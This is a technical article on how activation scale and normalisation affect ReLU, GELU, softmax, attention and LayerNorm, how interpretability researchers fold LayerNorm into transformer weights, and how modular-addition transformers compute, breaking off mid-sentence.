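# Activation scale and normalisation in the interpretation of transformer MLP layers

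## Scale and shift in ReLU, softmax and LayerNorm

Activation scale is the size of the vectors that a neural network computes between input and output, as distinct from their directions. Normalisation resets this size to a standard value. Both complicate mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour from its weights and internal activations. Interpretability researchers usually attach meanings to directions. For example, one direction might stand for French text and another for a plural subject. Whether researchers can safely ignore size depends on the operation that receives the vector, because the main operations in a transformer respond to size quite differently.

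Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it outputs one number, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The logits determine the probability the model assigns to each possible next token.

### The residual stream and its layers

The model carries a vector called the residual stream at every token position. It starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that token, and each layer adds its output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At the end, an unembedding matrix maps the stream to the logits.

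Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer contains several heads. A head computes a query, q = W_Q x, from the stream x at the current position. It also computes a key, k_j = W_K y_j, and a value, v_j = W_V y_j, from the stream y_j at each position j that it can look back to. The dot product q·k_j, divided by a fixed constant, is the score of position j. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, called the attention pattern. The head averages the values with these weights, and another matrix, W_O, maps the average back into the stream.

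MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately. The layer multiplies the stream vector by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number per neuron, called its pre-activation. It then applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU or GELU to each pre-activation, and a second matrix maps the results back into the stream. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

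The remaining ingredient is normalisation, and its position has changed over the years. In the original transformer it came after each layer's output had joined the stream, a layout that *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) calls Post-LN. Most later models use the pre-norm layout, in which each layer receives a normalised copy of the stream while the stream itself carries on unnormalised. Writing h for the stream and LN for the normalisation, one block computes

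a = Attention(LN₁(h))

m = MLP(LN₂(h + a))

new h = h + a + m

Nothing in these equations limits the size of h. According to *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025), activations in pre-norm models can grow exponentially with depth. *Peri-LN* (2025) reports the same pattern in its comparison of layouts, and studies a newer arrangement that normalises each layer's output as well as its input. Because of this growth, a vector of length 10 may dominate the residual stream in an early layer but be negligible in a late one.

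### Why circuit analysis looks for sums

In circuit analysis, researchers identify the heads, neurons and connections responsible for a behaviour and work out what each contributes. Linear operations make this easy because W(a + b) = Wa + Wb, so one can study the effect of each part alone.

Elhage and colleagues applied this to a transformer with one attention layer and no MLP layers. They wrote the model as a product of the embedding, the attention layer and the unembedding, then multiplied it out into a sum with one term for each path from input token to logits. One term is the direct path, which skips the attention layer and can only capture which token tends to follow which ("Obama" after "Barack"). Each attention head adds one more term. The attention patterns are not linear in the input, so they ran the model once, recorded the patterns and held them fixed, which makes the logits a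 linear function of the tokens.

That analysis left out MLP layers and set layer normalisation aside because applying a nonlinear operation to a sum is not generally the same as applying it to each term and adding the results. For example, ReLU(2 − 3) is 0, but ReLU(2) + ReLU(−3) is 2. When additivity fails, it helps to know which simpler changes to the input still have a predictable effect on the output. The two that matter most here are a change of scale, which multiplies every entry of the input by the same positive number c, and a shift, which adds the same constant a to every entry.

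### ReLU and GELU

ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Multiplying x by a positive c cannot change its sign, so

ReLU(cx) = c ReLU(x) for every c > 0.

ReLU is positively homogeneous, meaning that multiplying its input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor. This holds for each neuron separately, so the factor can differ between neurons. Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which invertible linear maps can be moved from before a nonlinearity to after it. For ReLU, these are exactly the maps that reorder neurons and rescale each one by a positive factor, while for the sigmoid function they are only the reorderings. The raw activation of a ReLU neuron therefore means little by itself, since halving the neuron's incoming weights and bias and doubling its outgoing weights halves its activation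 without changing the function the network computes.

Unlike the effect of scaling, the effect of a shift on ReLU's output depends on each neuron's starting pre-activation. For example, ReLU maps three neurons with pre-activations (2, −0.5, −3) to (2, 0, 0). Adding 1 to each pre-activation changes the output to (3, 0.5, 0). The first neuron's output rises by the full 1, the second's rises by only 0.5 because its pre-activation started below zero, and the third's stays at 0 because its pre-activation is still negative.

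A bias is a shift built into the layer, and it spoils the scaling rule too. Suppose a neuron has weights w and bias −1, and the input x gives w·x = 0.5. The pre-activation is −0.5 and the neuron is off. Now triple x without changing its direction: the pre-activation is 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, and the neuron is on. The switch happens at c = 2. In general

ReLU(c w·x + b) = c ReLU(w·x + b/c),

so enlarging the input has the same effect as shrinking the bias and then enlarging the output. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019) extends the identity to networks of any depth. Scaling the input by c gives c times the output of a network whose biases are all c times smaller. For very large inputs the biases hardly count. For inputs near zero they decide almost everything.

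Engineers who need exact behaviour under scaling have to design for it. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) describes denoising networks that should double the brightness of their output when the brightness of the input doubles. A ReLU network does this if it has no additive biases and no normalisation layer that adds shifts. If adding a constant to the input must also add it to the output, the ReLUs have to be replaced too. The design uses an operation that sorts channels in pairs, which, unlike ReLU, commutes with adding a constant.

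GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*, define it as GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. GELU does not follow the scaling rule, even without a bias. For nonzero x, the rule would require Φ(cx) = Φ(x), which holds only when c = 1 because Φ is strictly increasing. For example, GELU(1) is about 0.84, so proportionality would make GELU(2) about 1.68, but it is about 1.95. For negative inputs, doubling the input can bring the output closer to zero, as GELU(−1) is about −0.16 and GELU(−2) is about −0.05.

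GELU departs only mildly from proportionality when the scale factor c is very large or very small. Since GELU(cx) = c·xΦ(cx), a large c pushes Φ(cx) towards 0 or 1, and the function approaches ReLU. A small c pushes Φ(cx) towards one half, and the neuron becomes nearly linear. Scale therefore sets how sharply a GELU neuron switches, and an argument that relies on ReLU's proportionality carries over to GELU only for neurons whose inputs are far from zero.

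### Softmax

Softmax turns a list of scores s₁, …, s_n into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

p_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_n)).

Softmax is shift invariant, meaning that adding the same constant a to every score leaves the weights unchanged. The addition multiplies every exponential by exp(a), which cancels because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. For example, scores of (2, 1, 0) and (7, 6, 5) give the same weights, about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09).

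Multiplying the scores changes the weights. Doubling the scores (2, 1, 0) to (4, 2, 0) gives weights of about (0.87, 0.12, 0.02), and halving them to (1, 0.5, 0) gives about (0.51, 0.31, 0.19). The ratio of two weights is p_i/p_j = exp(s_i − s_j), which depends only on the difference between their scores. A shift leaves that difference unchanged, but a factor β multiplies it and so raises the ratio to the power β. In the example, doubling the scores increases the ratio of the top weight to the second from 2.7 to 7.4.

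*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) treats β as an inverse temperature, a term from physics. High β (low temperature) concentrates the weight on the largest score, and as β falls to zero the weights become equal. Changing β while keeping it positive preserves the ranking of the scores but changes the weights a head uses to average its values, so a head that puts 87% of its weight on one token behaves differently from one that puts 51% there.

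### Attention and the size of its inputs

Attention weights always sum to 1, but they still depend on the scale of unnormalised inputs. Ignoring biases, multiplying the whole stream by c at every position multiplies each query and each key by c, and so multiplies each score by c². Doubling the stream turns scores of (2, 1, 0) into (8, 4, 0). The weights become about (0.98, 0.02, 0.0003), so a head that had spread its attention over three tokens now puts almost all of it on one.

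*Multi-Head Attention* (2020) expands an attention score with query bias b_Q and key bias b_K into four terms. The two that contain b_K are the same for every key, so softmax cancels them. When the stream is scaled by c, the remaining terms grow at different rates. The term that pairs the query's content with the key's content grows as c², while the term that pairs b_Q with the key's content grows only as c. A larger stream therefore also makes a token's match with the particular query count for more, relative to its tendency to attract attention from any query.

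The size of a single key can affect whether any query gives it the highest score. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, showed that a key can never receive the highest score if it lies strictly inside the convex hull of the other keys, which is the set of all their weighted averages. The score of such a key is the same weighted average of the other keys' scores, so it cannot exceed the largest of them.

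A key with a large norm can easily prevent another key from being selected, meaning that no query gives that other key the highest score. Consider four keys in the plane: (10, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) and (1, 0.5). The last is a weighted average of the other three, with weights 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Its score for any query is therefore the same weighted average of their scores, so it can never exceed all three. If all four keys are rescaled to length 1, the last becomes about (0.89, 0.45). A query of length 1 in the same direction then gives it a score of 1, ahead of 0.89 for the formerly long key. Any key in a set of distinct keys of equal length can be selected in this way, because a vector's dot product with itself is larger than its dot product with any other vector of the same length.

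Brody and colleagues also looked for unselectable keys in a four-layer GPT-2-style language model, with a stream of only 8 dimensions, that they trained on Wikipedia text. When they removed the rescaling step from its normalisation, 51% of the keys in the first layer were unselectable, as were between 32% and 37% in the other three. With rescaling, no keys were unselectable and the loss was lower.

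Eight dimensions is very few, however, compared with the 768 of GPT-2 small, and a point is much less likely to fall inside the hull of its neighbours when there are hundreds of dimensions. Brody and colleagues say that the effect matters mainly in small models. The guarantee is also limited, because it assumes that the query can point in any direction, whereas a head in a larger model usually has far fewer dimensions than the stream. Keys of equal length can end up inside one another's hull once the head has projected them down. The growth of scores with c² holds whatever the width of the model or the head.

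### Adding the same vector everywhere

Shift invariance gives attention a kind of indifference that MLP layers lack. Suppose the same vector u joins the input of every key. Each score changes from q·W_K y_j to

q·W_K y_j + q·W_K u,

and the added term does not depend on j. Softmax removes it, and the attention pattern stays as it was.

The key bias adds the same vector to every key, so it should have no effect. Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, proved this and then checked it on trained models. They took versions of the language model RoBERTa-large that others had trained for classification and replaced the biases with random numbers between −5 and 5. On a sentiment task, random key biases left accuracy unchanged at 96.4%. Random query biases reduced it to 70.1%, and random value biases to 49.1%, about what guessing would give. They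 also trained GPT-2 small from scratch with and without key biases and found no significant difference in loss.

Softmax cancels only part of the effect of adding the same vector u to the stream at every position, because queries, keys and values are all computed from that stream. Through the keys, u adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, and this cancels in the softmax. Through the queries, it adds a term to each score that differs from key to key, which does not cancel. Through the values, it adds a fixed vector to the head's output, because the attention weights sum to 1. The key term cancels only if u is added after normalisation, since a vector added before it changes different positions by different amounts. Rotary position embeddings, which many newer models use, also prevent the cancellation, because they rotate each key by an angle that depends on its position and so make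 the extra term vary along the sequence.

An MLP layer does not cancel u. Adding u shifts each neuron's pre-activation by w·u, which differs between neurons, and some neurons cross their thresholds. The neuron from the earlier example, with w·x = 0.5 and bias −1, switches on when w·u exceeds 0.5. A component that writes the same vector at every position can therefore have no effect on a head's attention weights through the keys and still change which neurons fire in the next MLP layer.

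### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, introduced LayerNorm to speed up training, with recurrent networks chiefly in mind. For a vector x with d entries, let μ be the mean of the entries and σ their standard deviation:

μ = (x₁ + … + x_d) / d

σ = √( ((x₁ − μ)² + … + (x_d − μ)²) / d )

LayerNorm(x) = γ ⊙ (x − μ**1**) / σ + β

Here **1** is the vector whose entries are all 1, the symbol ⊙ stands for entry-by-entry multiplication, and γ and β are a learned gain and bias, the same for every token. The numbers μ and σ are new for each token. RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute, leaves out the mean and usually the bias:

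RMS(x) = √( (x₁² + … + x_d²) / d )

RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / RMS(x)

The denominator, σ or RMS(x), is the normalisation scale. Multiplying x by a positive constant c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by c in each formula, so the output is unchanged. Adding a constant to every entry of x raises μ by the same constant, so LayerNorm removes it, but RMSNorm does not.

For example, let x = (3, 3, 1, 1), with no gain or bias. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so LayerNorm gives (1, 1, −1, −1). It gives the same output for 10x = (30, 30, 10, 10) and for x + 5 = (8, 8, 6, 6). RMSNorm gives about (1.34, 1.34, 0.45, 0.45) for x and 10x, but about (1.13, 1.13, 0.85, 0.85) for x + 5.

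Implementations of LayerNorm add a small number ε under the square root to avoid division by zero. *Flat oceans* (2026) includes ε in its definition, which leaves the invariance to shifts exact but makes the invariance to scale approximate. With ε at 0.00001, a usual value, and a variance near 1, the error is a few parts in a million. The error matters only for vectors that are very close to zero after centring.

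Where the normalisation is applied matters more. Ba and colleagues applied it to the neurons' summed inputs, after the weight matrix, where it also cancels a rescaling of the weights. They noted that it no longer does so if only the input to the weights is normalised. A pre-norm transformer normalises the input this way, so doubling the residual stream does not change what a head or an MLP layer computes. The factor c² disappears from the attention scores, and an MLP layer's output depends only on the direction of its input. But doubling an MLP layer's input weights still doubles the weighted sums that its neurons receive.

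| Operation | Every input entry multiplied by c > 0 | Same constant added to every input entry |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map, no bias | Output multiplied by c | Output moves by a fixed vector |
| ReLU, no bias | Output multiplied by c | Active neurons move; some neurons switch on or off |
| ReLU layer with bias | Same as dividing the bias by c, then multiplying the output by c; neurons can switch | Neurons can switch |
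| GELU | Not proportional; switching gets sharper as c grows | Each neuron changes by a different amount |
| Softmax | Sharper for c > 1, flatter for c < 1; ranking unchanged | No change |
| Attention pattern, unnormalised stream, no biases | Scores multiplied by c² | No change if only the keys' inputs shift |
| LayerNorm | No change, apart from ε | No change |
| RMSNorm | No change, apart from ε | Output changes |

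### The geometry of LayerNorm

The formulas have a simple picture behind them. Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, break LayerNorm, before its gain and bias, into three steps:

1. Remove the part of x that points along **1**.
2. Scale what remains to length 1.
3. Multiply by √d.

Subtracting the mean removes the component of x along the all-ones direction, because μ**1** is the projection of x onto that direction. The remainder is perpendicular to **1** and has length √d times σ, so dividing by σ leaves a vector of length √d. Every input therefore lands on a sphere of radius √d inside the (d − 1)-dimensional space perpendicular to **1**. In the example, (3, 3, 1, 1) splits into (2, 2, 2, 2) and (1, 1, −1, −1), and the second part already has length 2, which is √4. RMSNorm doesn't subtract the mean,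 so it puts its outputs on a sphere of the same radius in the full d-dimensional space. The gain then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid and LayerNorm's bias moves it, so the vector that reaches the next layer need not have length √d.

LayerNorm discards each token's mean activation and the length of the vector left after subtracting that mean. Gupta and colleagues point out that the gain and bias cannot restore these two values, which vary between tokens, because the same gain and bias apply to every token.

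Zhang and Sennrich hypothesised that LayerNorm does not need to subtract the mean. In their tests, RMSNorm, which omits this step, matched LayerNorm's results and cut running time by 7% to 64%. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven trained language models and measured the angle between the residual stream and the all-ones vector **1** before each normalisation. In six of the seven, the angle averaged about 90 degrees with little spread, so there was almost no mean to subtract. These six included the two Llama models, which use RMSNorm and never subtract a mean. In models that Gupta and colleagues trained themselves, randomly chosen directions gave the same angle, which suggests that the all-ones direction is not special.

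Centring may still matter. The one exception was GPT-2 XL, and interpretability researchers often study the GPT-2 family. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* (2026) warns that leaving the mean unconstrained can make activations vary more from layer to layer. Brody and colleagues also found that centring can help attention heads average over tokens. When all keys are perpendicular to **1**, a query along **1** scores them equally, so the head can take a plain average. Their small one-layer model learned to find the most frequent token in a sequence this way, and without centring it needed three times as many training steps.

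Centring does not interfere with splitting a computation into sums. It is a linear projection, so an analyst can fold it into the neighbouring weight matrices along with the gain and bias. The division is harder to handle because the standard deviation depends on every entry. Suppose 2 is added to the first entry of (3, 3, 1, 1). Centring alone would change the result by (1.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5), whatever the other entries were. But the standard deviation also rises from 1 to about 1.66, so LayerNorm's output goes from (1, 1, −1, −1) to about (1.51, 0.30, −0.90, −0.90). How much the added 2 contributes therefore depends on everything else in the stream, and adding it shrinks the contribution of everything else.

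## Folding LayerNorm into the weights

Folding merges LayerNorm's centring, gain and bias into the weight matrices on either side. This changes the stored weights but not the model's predictions, and it reduces each LayerNorm to a division by one number per token.

Elhage and colleagues described the method in an appendix to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). TransformerLens, an open-source library by Nanda and Bloom, then applied it by default for years. Many interpretability researchers use the library to load and inspect models.

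### Path expansion up to the neuron

Elhage and colleagues limited their path expansion to attention-only models with at most two layers. They saw no way to expand through an MLP layer as they had through attention, because an MLP layer has a GELU between its two matrices. They also left MLP layers out because they had made much less progress in working out what individual MLP neurons respond to, which they called a major weakness of the work.

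Their expansion still reaches the neurons' inputs, because pre-activations are a linear function of the residual stream. For a transformer with one attention layer followed by one MLP layer, ignoring biases and LayerNorm, the pre-activations at a position are

W_in W_E t + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_j W_in W_OV^h W_E t_j

Here W_in is the MLP layer's input matrix and W_E is the embedding matrix. The vector t selects the current token, and t_j selects the token at position j. A^h_j is head h's attention weight on position j, and W_OV^h is the product of that head's output and value matrices. The first term is the current token's direct contribution to each neuron, which can be positive or negative. The remaining terms are the contributions from the tokens that each head attends to.

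The path from a neuron's activation to the logits is also linear if the MLP layer is the model's last. The product of the unembedding and the MLP layer's output matrix then gives each neuron's effect on every logit. In a deeper model, the residual stream that reaches a later MLP layer contains the outputs of earlier MLP layers, and the expansion has to stop at each of those outputs.

These formulas omit LayerNorm, although the models applied it every time a layer read from the stream. Folding justifies most of that omission.

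### The folding steps

Let P = I − **11**ᵀ/d be the matrix that subtracts a vector's mean from each of its d entries, and let diag(γ) be the matrix with the gain γ on its diagonal. Then

LayerNorm(x) = (1/σ) diag(γ) P x + β

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), which measures connections between components directly from the weights, starts from this form. Everything except σ is the same for every token. An MLP layer with input matrix W_in and bias b_in therefore computes the pre-activations

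W_in LayerNorm(x) + b_in = (1/σ) W_in diag(γ) P x + (W_in β + b_in)

**Folding the gain and bias.** The analyst replaces the layer's input weights and bias with

W′ = W_in diag(γ)

b′ = b_in + W_in β

Folding the LayerNorm gain into W_in multiplies each column of W_in by the gain of the stream entry that the column reads. The query, key and value matrices and the unembedding also read from the stream after a LayerNorm, so the gain can be folded into them in the same way.

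**Centring the input matrices.** The input to W′ now has mean zero, so adding the same constant to every entry in a row of W′ doesn't change the output. The analyst removes this freedom by subtracting each row's mean from that row, which gives W″ = W′P. The gain has to be folded in before centring because multiplying by it can give a mean-zero vector a nonzero mean, so centring the original W_in would change the result.

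**Centring the weights that write to the residual stream.** Every later LayerNorm removes anything a layer adds along the all-ones direction. The analyst can therefore replace the MLP layer's output matrix W_out with P W_out and its output bias b_out with P b_out, where P is the matrix that subtracts the mean, and do the same for the attention output matrices, the token embeddings and any position embeddings. Once everything added to the residual stream is centred, the stream has mean zero throughout the model.

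Centring either vector is enough when taking the dot product between one neuron's output vector and another neuron's input row, because P² = P. But researchers also compare weights by length or cosine similarity, and an unused all-ones component in either vector distorts those measures. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025), a study of MLP neurons in language models, centres both the input and the output weights to remove such components. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) does the same for the attention heads of CLIP, a model that links images to text.

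### A worked example

In this example, the stream has four entries and the MLP layer has two neurons. LayerNorm has gain γ = (2, 1, 1, 0.5) and bias β = (1, 0, 0, 0). For x = (3, 3, 1, 1), the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the normalised vector is (1, 1, −1, −1). Applying the gain and bias gives (3, 1, −1, −0.5).

| Stage | Neuron A: weights | Neuron A: bias | Neuron B: weights | Neuron B: bias |
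|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 3, 1, 4) | −2 | (−0.5, −1, 1, 2) | 1.5 |
| Gain and bias folded in | (2, 3, 1, 2) | −1 | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 |
| Rows centred | (0, 1, −1, 0) | −1 | (−1, −1, 1, 1) | 1 |

The original weights act on (3, 1, −1, −0.5) and give neuron A a pre-activation of 3 + 3 − 1 − 2 − 2 = 1. The folded and centred weights act on (1, 1, −1, −1) and give the same value, 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. Neuron B's pre-activation is −3 with either set of weights.

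Neuron A's pre-activation is (x₂ − x₃)/σ − 1, so it depends on the difference between the second and third entries of the stream. The fourth entry affects it only through σ, even though its original weight of 4 makes it look like the main input. The gain halves that weight to 2, which is the row's average, and LayerNorm cancels the average.

### Two simplifications that rest on softmax

The unembedding matrix can also be simplified, because adding a constant to every logit does not change the softmax output. The matrix has one row per vocabulary token, and the analyst subtracts the average row from each row. This subtracts the mean logit from every logit and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Centring the matrix in this way removes constant shifts from attributions. For example, an MLP neuron that adds 5 to every logit has no effect on the prediction, yet it looks important under the original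 matrix. Its contribution is zero once the matrix is centred.

Centring the unembedding works only if the logits go straight into softmax. Some models first apply a soft cap, a function that squeezes the logits into a fixed range. Adding a constant to every logit before the cap changes the differences between them after it. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py*, a listing of the library's source code, shows that the library will not centre the unembedding of such models.

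The other simplification concerns the value biases in attention. Head h averages the values W_V y_j + b_V with weights A_j that sum to 1, so its output is

W_O Σ_j A_j (W_V y_j + b_V) = W_O Σ_j A_j W_V y_j + W_O b_V

The last term is the same whatever the head attends to, so the analyst can add every head's W_O b_V to the attention layer's output bias and then set b_V to zero. After folding, b_V also includes LayerNorm's bias β multiplied by W_V, so that part moves to the output bias too. Each head's output then contains only what it has copied from the tokens it attends to, and a constant no longer inflates the apparent importance of one head over another.

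### Why a ReLU layer has no constant to drop

An analyst can centre the unembedding matrix along both dimensions without changing the model's output probabilities. Subtracting each row's mean from its entries has no effect because the final LayerNorm's output has mean zero, and subtracting the average row from every row shifts all the logits equally, which does not change the softmax output. For an MLP layer's input matrix, only subtracting each row's own mean is safe.

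Centring across rows would subtract the average pre-activation from every neuron's pre-activation. In the example, the pre-activations are 1 and −3, which ReLU turns into (1, 0). Their average is −1, so centring gives 2 and −2, which ReLU turns into (2, 0). The MLP layer would then write twice as much into the stream. With other numbers, centring could switch neurons on or off.

*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, describes the contrast in terms of symmetries, changes to the weights that leave the network's function unchanged. A matrix followed by softmax has a translation symmetry, which adds the same vector to all its rows. For activation functions that act on each neuron separately, the survey gives reordering the neurons (permutation) as the general symmetry. ReLU also allows positive rescaling, which is not a translation.

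A shift might still be possible if another change to the weights could undo it. For instance, if a neuron is on for every input, raising its bias adds a constant to the layer's output, which the output bias can cancel. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that produce such exceptions. It also proves that a positive-measure set of parameters has no symmetries beyond permutation and scaling. For networks in that set, no adjustment elsewhere can undo a shift in a neuron's pre-activation. ReLU layers therefore have no general rule like the one for softmax, and an analyst who wants to drop a constant has to check which neurons it would switch on or off.

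### The division that remains

Folding leaves the factor 1/σ in front of the weights. In the example, neuron A's pre-activation is (x₂ − x₃)/σ − 1, which is 1 when σ = 1. Suppose an attention head now adds 4 to the first entry of the stream, which has a folded weight of zero for neuron A. The stream becomes (7, 3, 1, 1), σ rises to about 2.45, and the pre-activation falls to about −0.18, so with ReLU the neuron switches off. The head affects the neuron only through σ.

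Elhage and colleagues dealt with this by treating the division as a variable reweighting of paths. Dividing by a number commutes with every linear map along a path, so one can move it to the front. If the stream is a sum of an embedding e and head outputs h₁ and h₂, then

W″(e + h₁ + h₂)/σ = W″e/σ + W″h₁/σ + W″h₂/σ

All three terms have the same σ, so their relative sizes do not depend on it. An analyst can fairly say that h₁ contributed twice as much as h₂ to a neuron on a particular token. The sum does not show what would have happened without h₁, because removing h₁ would also have changed σ. Many analyses ignore this change and hold σ at its recorded value.

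The comparison is harder between layers. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that paths through different sets of layers are not easily comparable, giving the example of virtual attention heads, which are combinations of heads in different layers that act like a single head. Each normalisation along a path scales its contribution by 1/σ, and σ differs between layers and tokens. Suppose two heads in different layers have identical folded value and output matrices, and both attend fully to a position where the stream contains the same vector v. If σ at that position is 2 in the earlier layer and 20 in the later one, the later head's output from v is a tenth as large, which can't be seen from the weights alone. Such differences can be large in pre-norm models, where the stream often grows with depth.

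The division does no harm in some special cases. In the first attention layer, one can normalise every row of the embedding table once and then ignore the LayerNorm. Elhage and colleagues did this for their one-layer models, which added position information only to the queries and keys, so the stream entering the first layer depended on the token alone. Batch normalisation would remove the problem altogether, because after training it divides by a fixed estimate of the standard deviation and the entire operation folds into the weights. Elhage and colleagues suggested training transformers with it for this reason, despite the complications it causes in language models. Later researchers instead fine-tuned existing GPT-2 models until the models worked without the division.

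### Turning LayerNorm into RMSNorm

If every vector in the residual stream has mean zero, LayerNorm and RMSNorm divide by the same number, so a model with centred writing matrices can use RMSNorm, which requires less computation. *Enjoy Your Layer Normalization with the Computational Efficiency of RMSNorm* credits earlier work from 2023 with showing this for pre-norm transformers, and determines the conditions under which it holds for networks in general.

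The algorithm traces each LayerNorm's input backwards. If the input comes from a linear layer, centring that layer's weights makes the input's mean zero. If it comes from multiplication by a number, the algorithm continues further back. If it comes from a residual addition, it must be possible to make the mean of every branch zero. This is generally impossible for a nonlinear function such as ReLU, because no fixed change to earlier weights can remove its output's mean. The centred layers must also feed only into LayerNorms, since any other component that takes their output might depend on the mean.

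None of GPT-2's 25 LayerNorms passes this strict test, because the residual stream begins with an embedding, which the algorithm does not treat as a linear layer. Adding one centring operation after the embedding makes all 25 replaceable. TransformerLens gets the same effect without an extra operation by centring the embedding tables. In tests on five kinds of model, including GPT-2 and BERT, the replacement cut running time by about 2% to 12% without changing the outputs.

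The result confirms that centring can be folded into the weights without changing what the model computes. The division remains, as it does in RMSNorm. The exact equivalence can fail during training, because dropout randomly zeroes activations, which gives a centred vector a nonzero mean again.

### Folding in current practice

Until 2026, TransformerLens's standard class, HookedTransformer, folded LayerNorm into the weights by default. On 17 April, Larson (2026) announced a new class, TransformerBridge, in *TransformerLens 3.0*. It wraps the original implementation from Hugging Face, the main repository of open models, and keeps its raw weights. Larson's main reason was the maintenance burden of the old class, which required the developers to reimplement every new architecture and could introduce bugs each time. Researchers who want the old processing have to call enable_compatibility_mode.

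Version 3.0 deprecated HookedTransformer but still included it. According to a note in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), version 4.0.0 removed it in September 2026. That paper's experiments used version 2.16.1, in which folding was automatic. Anyone repeating such a weight comparison with a current version has to request the processing, or the comparison will run on different matrices.

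TransformerLens' documentation page *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* still recommends folding for direct logit attribution and warns that raw weights give wrong attributions. It advises against folding when the logits have to match Hugging Face's. In exact arithmetic, centring the unembedding is the only default step that changes the logits, but the others can introduce small rounding errors.

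Those errors matter most in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many MLP blocks, because a tiny error can change which block a token goes to. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* recommends leaving the weights of such models unprocessed, and the old class skipped folding for them automatically. It also skipped folding for OLMo 2, which normalises after each layer instead of before it and so has no preceding gain to fold into the matrices that read from the residual stream.

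Many newer models, including Llama and Qwen2, use RMSNorm, which leaves less to fold. According to the documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, only the gain should be folded into the reading weights, with no bias and no centring. Under RMSNorm, removing the all-ones component from the weights would change what the model computes.

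## How scale passes through a ReLU layer in a modular-addition transformer

Folding cannot remove the division by σ, so it helps to start with a model that has no normalisation. The models that researchers have analysed most thoroughly are small transformers of this kind, trained to add two numbers a and b modulo p, which means giving the remainder when a + b is divided by p. With p = 59, for example, 50 + 50 gives 41.

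### What the first analysis left open

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer ReLU transformer on modular addition with p = 113. The input tokens are a, b and an equals sign, and the answer is the token with the largest logit at the equals sign. The model has a 128-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 512 neurons and no LayerNorm. It trained on 30% of the possible pairs and soon fitted them perfectly, but it got the remaining pairs right only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

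The trained model represents numbers as points on circles. For a whole number k, called a frequency, let ω = 2πk/p. The embedding of a contains the pair (cos ωa, sin ωa), which moves round a circle by the angle ω whenever a goes up by 1. Five frequencies mattered in this model. For each candidate answer c, the logit was close to a weighted sum of the five values of

cos(ω(a + b − c)).

These cosines all reach their maximum of 1 at the correct c. At a wrong c, they mostly differ and partly cancel. The formula explained 95% of the variance in the logits.

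Going from the separate angles ωa and ωb to the angle ω(a + b) takes a nonlinear step. Nanda and colleagues knew what entered the MLP layer, and they found cos(ω(a + b)) and sin(ω(a + b)) in its output, with more than 90% of the variance explained. They did not explain how the layer's 512 ReLUs turn that input into that output. Scale already had some role in their account, since two of the four attention heads mainly enlarged the number embeddings in the residual stream.

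### Clock and pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two versions of the model with p = 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had constant attention, so its attention layer could only add the vectors for a and b with equal weights. They concluded that the two versions usually learn different algorithms, with these logits for each frequency:

clock: cos(ω(a + b − c))

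pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c))

The clock algorithm adds the two angles, just as three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. This requires multiplying the two inputs, which ordinary attention can do. The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. The average lies inside the circle, and the answer depends on which pair of opposite slices of the disc contains it.

The extra factor in the pizza formula is the length of that average. It is 1 when a = b and close to 0 when the two points are nearly opposite each other, because their average then falls near the centre, where the slices are hard to tell apart. Zhong and colleagues proved that any sum that is linear in the sines and cosines of both inputs and treats a and b alike must contain this factor. When they restricted the constant-attention model to one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance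 in its logits and the clock formula about 75%.

They also pointed out that absolute values, which ReLUs can easily compute, are enough to double an angle, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. But the networks they trained did something more complicated, and they found out what the MLP layer computes by running it on every input.

### Separating length from direction

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the layer does it. They used constant attention with a weight of one half, p = 59 and 512 neurons, and focused mainly on one trained model with frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22.

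Take a single frequency. By a standard trigonometric identity, the average of the two embeddings is

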